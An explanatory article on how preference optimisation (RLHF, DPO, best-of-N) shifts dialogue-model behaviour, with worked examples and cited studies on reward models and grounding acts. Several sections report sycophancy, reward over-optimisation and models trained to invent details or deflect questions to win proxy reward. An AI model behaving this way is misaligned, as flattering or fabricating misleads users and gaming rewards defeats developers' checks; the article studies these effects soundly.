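# How preference optimisation changes the way dialogue models converse, and how reward models are checked

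## How dialogue models are trained and what their behaviour is compared with

A dialogue model is a language model that answers people in conversation; ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it on example replies so that it learns to act as an assistant, and finally adjust it using judgements about which of two replies is better. The last stage is called preference optimisation, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference optimisation makes models more useful, but it also changes conversational habits that nobody set out to change, such as how often a model asks questions, how long its replies are, how confident it sounds and how readily it agrees with the user.

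### From text predictor to assistant

Training a dialogue model starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Given "How long should I roast a chicken?", a base model may produce a cooking time or five more questions, as if continuing a list on a web page, since both are plausible continuations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem that predicting a web page and following a user's instructions are different objectives. It describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its base model GPT-3 and which is the standard example of the training sequence.

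Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good replies to sample prompts, and the model trains on them until it imitates them. OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. The result behaves like an assistant, though it does not always give the same reply, because a language model is a probability distribution over replies. Seen that way, it is called a policy. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the fine-tuned model has only two replies to the chicken prompt. With probability 0.3 it asks, "Is it a whole bird, and how much does it weigh?" With probability 0.7 it answers, "About an hour and twenty minutes at 190 °C." (All numbers in the chicken example are invented.)

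A rater reads both replies and marks one as better, which makes a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine replies at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Suppose the rater of the chicken replies picks the answer, perhaps because it is useful straight away and the question would require another turn.

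That is one vote. The developer needs a score that predicts votes on replies that no one has rated, and a reward model supplies it. Developers usually take the SFT model and swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the votes:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) )

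The right-hand side equals σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. If the reward model scores the answer 1.5 and the question 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the answer is 75%. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.29 if the rater chose the answer and 1.39 if the rater chose the question, so choices that the model rated less likely shift the scores more. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

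Raters' preference votes are noisy. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on votes from most of these raters predicted that group's votes with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining raters' votes with 69.6% accuracy.

### Reward minus a penalty

Preference optimisation changes the policy so that it earns more reward without moving too far from where it started:

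maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the SFT model it began as, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The symbol β stands for optimisation pressure, so a larger β weakens the penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form of the objective. Rafailov and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues put β in front of the penalty instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

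The chicken example shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. With β = 1, a policy that always gives the answer earns a reward of 1.5 but incurs a penalty of 0.36, for a net 1.14. The unchanged SFT model does slightly better, with an average reward of 1.17 and no penalty. The best policy lies between these two. It asks the question 12% of the time, down from 30%, and nets 1.28. At β = 2, the question's share drops to about 5%. The rate falls even if the raters had no view on how often an assistant should ask questions.

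In general the ideal policy takes each reply's starting probability, multiplies it by exp( β r(x, y) ), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( β r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor.

Why have a penalty at all? Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons. A reward model is accurate only on replies that resemble those it trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring replies and lose its variety. Ouyang and colleagues tested a range of penalties. Human ratings were poor with no penalty and also poor with a coefficient of 2; the best values lay around 0.01 to 0.02, a β of 50 to 100 in the notation used here. (The size of β means something only relative to the scale of the rewards, so this does not compare with the β of the chicken example.)

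For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so computing the ideal policy directly is impractical. Three procedures approximate it instead.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the scores and adjusts the policy's weights to make replies with better scores more likely. It limits how much a single update can gain by changing a reply's probability. According to Shapira and colleagues, PPO approximates the ideal policy when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough.

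Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the ideal policy for r instead of π and substituted the result into Bradley-Terry. The awkward Z(x) cancels, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from preference pairs alone:

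loss = −log σ( (1/β) × [ log( π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x) ) − log( π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x) ) ] )

with y₁ the preferred reply. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. In the chicken example with β = 1, the answer's log-probability has gone up by 0.22 and the question's has gone down by 0.88. The gap between those changes is 1.1, the same as the difference in reward. A DPO-trained policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, but only once training has happened. Anyone who wants to inspect the reward beforehand has to train a reward model on the same pairs.

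Best-of-N draws N replies from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights, so N takes over the role of β. With N = 4, the chicken prompt gets the clarifying question only if all four replies are questions, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or under 1%.

### What InstructGPT gained and what it lost

Raters preferred the replies of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of an SFT model of the same size in 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons. The figure was 85 ± 3% against GPT-3, and 71 ± 4% against GPT-3 with a prompt carefully written to make it follow instructions. Raters even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Raters who had contributed no training data had much the same preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input,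 21% of InstructGPT's outputs included information that was not in the input, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The loss showed up on standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call it an "alignment tax", meaning that the training that aligns a model with its users lowers its performance on some tasks. These are their results for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
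|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. During its PPO training, the developers mixed in updates that raise the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, and this recovered most of the lost performance. Strengthening the KL penalty was less effective. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty a hundred times the default did not fully restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. So a policy can lose particular abilities even when its KL divergence from its starting point stays small.

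The SFT column shows that about a third of the fall in translation, and all of the fall on HellaSwag, happened before PPO began.

### Several rewards at once

Developers have since moved away from a single reward model because, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply to almost anything but can be opaque, while rewards that a program can verify are reliable but need a checkable outcome. A request for advice about a quarrel with a sister, unlike a mathematics problem, mostly has no such outcome.

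*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes general-purpose reinforcement learning that combines three kinds of reward to pursue correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on the particular task. Rule-based functions check whatever a fixed rule can express. Outcome reward models score the finished reply. Generative reward models are language models that act as judges. The developers also add replies by human experts as anchors for style, to make the model sound close to natural human communication.

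Other laboratories adjust the reward to correct for known habits. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts the preference reward for length and adds a bonus for concise replies that are also good. The order of the stages also varies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of several specialist models, each separately trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

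Changing one part of the training mixture can alter the effect of the rest. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, attributes the model's behaviour after training to the set of reward signals and their relative weights.

### Side effects and the two baselines

A side effect of training is a change in behaviour that the designers did not aim at. Identifying one requires knowing what they did aim at, which is unusually well documented for InstructGPT. The guidelines for its final evaluations told raters to count it as helpful to ask for clarification when an instruction was too confusing, and to mark down long or rambling answers. If a model trained to such guidelines came to ask less and write more, both changes would be side effects. Ouyang and colleagues noticed one such side effect, hedging. Asked what happens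 when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Their instruction to reward "epistemic humility" was presumably not meant for such questions, but they suspect that it contributed by leading raters to favour hedged replies, a preference the reward model then learned.

Finding a side effect means comparing the trained model with something, and researchers use two baselines.

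One comparison is with the same model before preference optimisation. If the prompts and sampling settings are identical, any difference in behaviour is an effect of that training stage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers 28% of the time, the SFT model 52% and the PPO model 76%. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished one would credit preference optimisation with the whole gain, when half of it came from SFT. If only answers that are both true and informative are counted, the figures are 25%, 27% and 75%, and almost all of the gain comes after SFT. InstructGPT's SFT baseline also differs slightly from the model that entered PPO. The baseline had gone through the example replies 16 times, whereas the model that entered PPO had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The 73.4%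 figure is therefore good evidence that the full recipe beats SFT, but slightly weaker evidence about PPO alone. Where a developer combines several rewards, a before-and-after comparison shows only their combined effect. Measuring the effect of one reward requires an experiment that varies it and holds the others fixed.

The other baseline is human speakers. Researchers count how often people do something in conversation, such as asking a clarifying question, and compare the model's rate with this human base rate. The comparison measures the gap but doesn't show its cause, since the gap may already have existed in the base model or may have appeared during SFT. It can also lead to the opposite conclusion from the before-and-after comparison. In the chicken example, training cut the model's rate of asking about the bird from 30% to 12%. That moved the model further from people if cooks who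 hear the same question ask half the time, but closer if they ask only 10% of the time.

Neither baseline can show that a change is bad. A model that asks fewer questions than it used to may have stopped asking for things the user had already said. The human rate is not a natural target either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a good model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its replies. When the goal is to resemble people, as it is for the style of *GLM-5*, a difference from human speakers means that the designers did not meet their goal. For an assistant that writes database queries, the same difference may not matter. Evaluators have to check what happened next before they can call fewer questions a harm, for instance whether a user with a three-kilogram bird took it out of the oven after an hour and twenty minutes.

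## Theory of how a reward changes the rate of a behaviour

The chicken example had only two replies. A real model can ask about the chicken in thousands of ways and answer in thousands more, so we have to sum over all of them to find how training changes the rate of asking. Shapira and colleagues did this for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Their main theorem holds for any behaviour that an evaluator can score reply by reply, including asking a question.

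### The covariance rule

In the formula for the ideal policy, call the factor exp( β × reward ) a reply's weight, w. The rescaling factor Z is then the average weight of the starting policy's replies. Let g equal 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for a reply that does not, so that the average of g is the behaviour's rate. If E₀ stands for an average over the starting policy's replies to one prompt, then

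new rate = E₀[ g × w ] / E₀[ w ]

Subtracting the old rate, E₀[ g ], and putting everything over the same denominator gives

new rate − old rate = ( E₀[ g × w ] − E₀[ g ] × E₀[ w ] ) / E₀[ w ] = Cov₀( g, w ) / Z

The expression in brackets is the covariance between the behaviour and the weight. A behaviour becomes more common if the replies that show it tend to have above-average weights, and rarer if their weights tend to be below average. This result is exact for every β.

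The covariance does not depend on why the weights differ. Suppose a reward model gives longer replies higher scores but does not score questions differently from other replies of the same length. If the dialogue model's questions happen to be shorter than its other replies, training will still make questions rarer.

The comparison is also only between replies to the same prompt. If a model asks questions most often when prompts are vague, and all replies to a vague prompt score lower by the same amount, the lower scores don't affect how often it asks, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out. The change over a whole dataset is the average of the changes on its prompts.

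For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the rule has a more convenient form. Let p be the starting rate, m₁ the average weight of replies with the behaviour and m₀ the average weight of the rest:

new rate − old rate = p(1 − p) × ( m₁ − m₀ ) / Z

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀.

When optimisation pressure is weak, exp( β × reward ) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is roughly β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. For a yes-or-no behaviour this first-order rule becomes

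new rate − old rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

where the reward gap is the mean reward of replies that show the behaviour minus the mean reward of replies that do not.

### A model that asks in one reply out of five

Suppose a model asks a question in 20% of its replies to some prompt. All replies that ask a question get the same reward, and all other replies get a reward 0.5 higher. (These numbers are also invented.) At β = 1, a reply with a question has a weight of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, relative to the other replies. The original odds of a question were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 0.61 lowers the rate to 13.2%. At β = 4, the relative weight is 0.14 and the rate is 3.3%.

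At β = 1, the first-order rule gives 20% − 1 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 12%, which is close to the exact value. At β = 4 it gives −12%, which is impossible for a rate. The rule is useful for finding the direction of a change, and for estimating its size only when the change is small.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the starting policy is nearly certain. With the same gap at β = 1, a rate of 50% falls by 12 percentage points, but a rate of 1% falls by only 0.4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident enough in its knowledge to ignore the user's stance is effectively protected from becoming more sycophantic. This protection weakens under strong optimisation. A behaviour that starts at 1% and scores 0.5 higher than the alternatives reaches 7% at β = 4 and 60% at β = 10.

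Best-of-N has a covariance rule of its own. Let U be the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply. Then

new rate − old rate = N × Cov₀( g, Uᴺ⁻¹ )

The proof assumes that no two drafts tie for the top score, but in the example they tie constantly, so it is safer to calculate the rate directly. Best-of-4 returns a question only when all four drafts are questions, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The KL-penalised policy reaches that rate only at a β of about 10. Best-of-N lowers the rate this much because it uses the ranking of the replies and ignores the distances between their scores. If questions scored only 0.05 lower, the KL-penalised policy at β = 1 would still produce questions 19.2% of the time, but best-of-4 would cut the rate to 0.16%.

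### When stronger pressure reverses the direction

So far every question has had the same reward. If instead 98% of the questions score 0.55 below the other replies and 2%, perhaps unusually charming ones, score 2 above, the mean gap is still about −0.5.

| β | First-order rule | All questions score 0.5 lower | 2% of questions score 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
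| 2 | 4.0% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| 4 | −12.0% | 3.3% | 93.7% |

In the last column, the rate of asking falls at first and then rises sharply. An exponential weight grows much faster for a reply with a reward of 2 than for one with a reward of zero, so at β = 4 the charming questions, which were 0.4% of all replies at the start, make up almost all of them. Under best-of-N the rate also falls and then rises, but the rise comes later, because a charming question can be picked only if it is among the N replies drawn. The rate does not climb back above 20% until N reaches 56.

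Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a few responses that correct the user's mistake have very high rewards. Weak optimisation pressure then makes the model more sycophantic, while strong pressure makes it less so. The reversal can therefore help or harm, and the direction of a change can't be predicted from average rewards when pressure is strong.

A behaviour that is rare before training is also hard to forecast. The covariance rule uses only the starting policy's replies and their rewards, so a developer can sample some replies, score them and estimate the change at any β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate the change in the reward itself. On a summarising task and a safety task, the estimates usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but they needed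 more when the KL penalty was weak. This is because a sample can miss replies that are rare before training but common afterwards. In the last column of the table, for example, a sample of 100 replies has a 67% chance of containing no charming question, and would then suggest a rate of under 3% at β = 4, when the true rate is 94%.

### From raters to the reward gap

In preference optimisation, the gap comes from raters' votes. A comparison between two questions does not directly show whether raters prefer questions to other replies, so Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply shows the behaviour and the other does not. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds, log( P / (1 − P) ), where P is the probability that a rater prefers the reply with the behaviour, and then average over pairs. We call this average the raters' tilt.

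If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the reward gap equals the tilt. This is because the trained reward model then reproduces every preference probability, so the difference in reward within each pair is the log-odds of the vote. The reward gap is the average of these differences.

In the example above, a gap of −0.5 would result if raters picked the other reply over the question in 62% of mixed pairs. Most raters might not notice such a mild preference, but at β = 4 it reduces how often the model asks a question from one time in five to one in thirty.

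The tilt can go against agreement even when raters prefer the agreeing reply in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are ordinary and raters prefer them 60% of the time, while the other 10% are appalling and raters prefer them 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds is −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close the win rate is to 100%, because a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh any number of weak preferences for it.

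Real preferences need not fit Bradley-Terry at all. The model implies that log-odds add up: the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. People are not always so consistent, and Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies in which the raters' tilt is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. For such cases they prove a weaker guarantee:

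reward gap ≥ tilt − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting votes on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so a tilt of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28. The guarantee weakens quickly for lopsided votes. If the probabilities range from 2% to 98%, the same error makes the correction about 1.0, and a tilt of 0.5 no longer guarantees a gap.

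Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because they find them more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, and that independent raters would therefore yield less sycophantic reward models.

### The smallest correction that stops an increase

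If the votes are biased and collecting new ones is impractical, a developer can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues ask for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, on condition that it agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. There is exactly one such policy. Training reaches it by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

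λ = max( 0, (1/β) × log( m₁/m₀ ) )

Subtracting λ multiplies the average weight of the agreeing replies by exp(−βλ). With λ set by the formula, this average equals m₀, so the odds of agreement stay the same as before training. If training would have reduced agreement without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

When rewards do not vary within a group, the penalty needed to hold the rate steady equals the reward gap at any β; otherwise it depends on β. In the charming-questions example, holding the rate at 20% requires a penalty of 0.17 at β = 2 and 1.02 at β = 4, so a penalty tuned for one training run may fail in the next. A flat penalty also leaves the relative probabilities within the group unchanged. After the correction at β = 4, the model again asks questions 20% of the time, but nearly all of them are still charming ones.

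Calculating λ for every prompt takes a lot of compute, and the values might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for a whole set of prompts, which keeps the average rate constant but lets the rate on individual prompts change. Either version needs a program that detects agreement with a false belief. The program will make mistakes, for instance on replies that endorse a view only by what they leave out, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit those mistakes. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues measure reward gaps and the direction of change but do not train a model with the penalty, so the correction remains theoretical.

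### When the behaviour is quality itself

True quality also varies between replies, so it can replace g in the covariance rule. The change in true quality is then its covariance with the weight, divided by Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the identity in this form. A small increase in β raises true quality if quality and reward are positively correlated among the replies the policy currently produces. They usually are at the start of training. As training moves towards replies that the reward model overrates, the correlation can fall to zero and then turn negative, so that true quality peaks and then declines. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

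Measuring it with human raters would take an enormous number of votes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model whose score counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

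best-of-N: gold score = d × ( a − b × d )

PPO: gold score = d × ( a − b × log d )

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-N the peak is at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose that formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000 and then checked it on N up to 60,000, where it still held.

With larger proxies, b was smaller, so the gold score declined later and less. More preference data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

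Gao and colleagues separate two causes. The first is noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects replies that the proxy overrates by chance, and the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. This noise makes optimisation less efficient but never lowers true quality. They attribute most of the decline in quality to the second cause, which is replies unlike any the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

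DPO and similar direct methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the decline in how often GPT-4 preferred the replies, and may have made it worse.

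In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain would require raising that number to its fourth power. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the best gold score rose with dataset size much as predicted. For the smallest of their three proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

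In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward was not matched by a rise in gold reward. But gold reward levelled off, never falling more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. This is compatible with the 2022 curves from Gao and colleagues, who ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it acted like stopping training early. Under a penalty, the policy settles somewhere along the curve and may never reach the part where gold reward falls steeply.

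Wang and colleagues also come close to directly testing the covariance rule, since they measured both what each proxy rewarded and what the policies learned. They asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. One proxy, built on the Qwen model, scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The starting policies made up details in 83% and 95% of cases, and after training against this proxy they did so in 97% and 100%. Training tends to leave a bad behaviour unchanged when the reward model neither rewards nor penalises it. The proxies gave roughly the same score whether or not a reply adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and the rate of adopting such answers barely changed, even though the gold reward for those replies was far lower.

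The first-order rule fails in one of their results. A proxy built on Llama gave invented details and honest uncertainty the same average score on the Qwen policy's starting replies, so the rule predicts no change in the policy's rate of invention. Yet training cut that rate from 83% to 17%. The policy had learned to deflect questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer, and the proxy did reward deflection on the new replies. As with the charming questions, a plausible reason is that these replies were too rare at the start to affect the average but scored well enough to become common during training.

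### What the theory idealises

The covariance rule describes a policy that can take any form, and trained networks fall short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence and found that best-of-N came close to that limit, while PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain even after extensive tuning. Training can also exploit habits that best-of-N selection does not. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, formatting came to account for 35% of the proxy reward that the gold reward did not support, but best-of-N showed no such effect with the same policy and proxy. A forecast from the starting policy's samples is therefore better evidence about the direction of a change than about its size, and it can miss habits that emerge only during training.

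The theory also holds the reward fixed. Developers often collect new votes on the trained policy's replies and retrain the reward model, which changes the gap partway through. Gao and colleagues calculated from their PPO formula that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which they did not check. Retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar replies but would not correct a bias that raters bring to every round. A fixed reward also does not suit every use of a model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) argues from the same reweighting formula that concentrating a model on one set of preferences makes it less adaptable when users' aims differ or change.

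Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately. If the reward favours questions about medical symptoms and disfavours questions about recipes, the ideal policy asks more about symptoms and less about recipes. A real network uses the same weights for both, so an update that discourages questions about recipes may also discourage questions about symptoms. The covariance rule has no term for this effect, so a developer can find it only by testing the trained model on prompts where the reward favoured the opposite change.

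## Training experiments on asking, clarifying and acknowledging

If raters mark down replies that contain questions, the covariance rule predicts that preference optimisation will make a dialogue model ask fewer of them. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people and models check that they understand each other, and repeated the measurement as an open model went through SFT and then DPO. Follow-up questions did become rarer during DPO. Other ways of checking understanding became more common, but their timing matched human practice less well than before.

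### Three grounding acts

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the participants in a conversation share. A turn that adds to it is a grounding act. Shaikh and colleagues picked three kinds of grounding act from the linguistic literature. They looked only at the more expert speaker, because users often describe a task to a model incompletely, and the model then has to find out what they mean.

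A clarifying question can prevent a misunderstanding about something already said. In one English lesson, a student explains that they lead their class, a bit like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5, then a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, was given the conversation up to just before the teacher's question and replied that leading a class is a big responsibility.

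A follow-up question takes what was said as understood and asks for more. When someone leaving for a new job said that their friends at work were upset about it, a human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new position, while GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and advice. Follow-up and clarifying questions are easy to confuse, so the researchers mention a simple test: putting "OK" in front. A follow-up question still sounds natural, as in "OK, are you happy about the new position?", but a clarifying question sounds odd, as in "OK, do you mean a head girl?"

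An acknowledgement, such as "I see" or "I understand", signals that the listener has followed. The researchers counted a turn as an acknowledgement only if it had no other purpose. If a model writes "I understand how you feel" and then gives four suggestions, the turn does not count. Some of the difference between people and models in how often they acknowledge may therefore be due to models writing longer turns.

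### Same conversation, different next turn

The human conversations came from three collections: trained crowdworkers giving emotional support to other crowdworkers, online English lessons, and one person trying to persuade another to donate to charity. Shaikh and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from each and cut them to the median length, which was 22 messages for emotional support, 92 for teaching and 20 for persuasion.

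For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist. They then compared the model's next turn with what the person had written. They returned to the human transcript for each new turn, so no model received an answer to its own question. This keeps the comparison fair, since person and model respond to the same context, but it can't show whether a model's question would have helped.

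GPT-4 labelled the turns. With a few examples in its prompt, it agreed well with the researchers' labels (an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). Without examples, it often confused follow-up and clarifying questions. The sample used to check its labels on emotional support contained only five clarifying questions, so its accuracy on this act, the rarest, is uncertain.

The first measure is the base rate, the share of turns that contain a given act. The second is Cohen's κ (kappa), a standard measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance:

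κ = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

Here the "raters" are the person and the model, and they agree on a turn if both perform the act or neither does. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. If GPT-3.5 had asked its questions at random, it would have agreed with the people in about 67% of turns, mostly because neither asked anything. Shaikh and colleagues report a κ of 0.12, which corresponds to agreement in about 71% of turns.

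The two measures are not fully independent, because κ can fall when a model asks fewer questions as well as when it asks them at the wrong moment. Even if GPT-3.5 had asked all of its follow-up questions where the person also asked one, κ could not have exceeded 0.48, because the person asked many more.

People don't reach a κ of 1 with each other either. Shaikh and colleagues took 50 of the emotional-support contexts and had two therapists or counsellors independently write the next turn for each. Their κ was 0.36 for follow-up questions, about 0.3 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifying questions, though the last figure comes from only four such questions.

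### GPT-3.5 and people in 2023

| Conversations | Act | People | GPT-3.5 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| | Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Teaching | Follow-up question | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| | Clarifying question | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |
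| Persuasion | Follow-up question | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| | Acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
| | Clarifying question | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 was, on average, 77.5% less likely than people to produce a grounding act. This is the mean of three reductions: 64.3% for follow-up questions, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. The first two are hard to reproduce from the table. Giving each collection equal weight yields about 48% for follow-up questions and 76% for acknowledgements. The follow-up figure is lower largely because GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did. GPT-3.5 clearly produced fewer grounding acts than people did, but the size of the gap depends on the setting and the method of averaging.

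To see what was missing, the researchers read 160 turns in which the person used a grounding act and the model did not. Of the cases they could classify, 44% were acknowledgements that showed empathy, 39% were follow-up questions asked either to learn more or to keep the conversation going, and 17% were clarifying questions.

These results describe models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave similar results on emotional support, with follow-up questions in 12.3% of turns. GPT-3.5 Instruct, which was trained with an older procedure, included them in 29.4% of turns, slightly more often than people did. This suggested that something in the newer training had made follow-up questions rarer, but OpenAI had not published enough about either procedure to identify the cause.

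### What changed during training

Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained a model themselves. They applied SFT to Mistral 7B, an open base model, using UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations. They saved ten checkpoints, or copies of the model, at even intervals during training and had each one write the next turns of the emotional-support conversations. Agreement with people showed no trend over the ten checkpoints.

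They then took the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with people and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs judged by a language model. Again they saved ten checkpoints. This time κ fell as training went on. Its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

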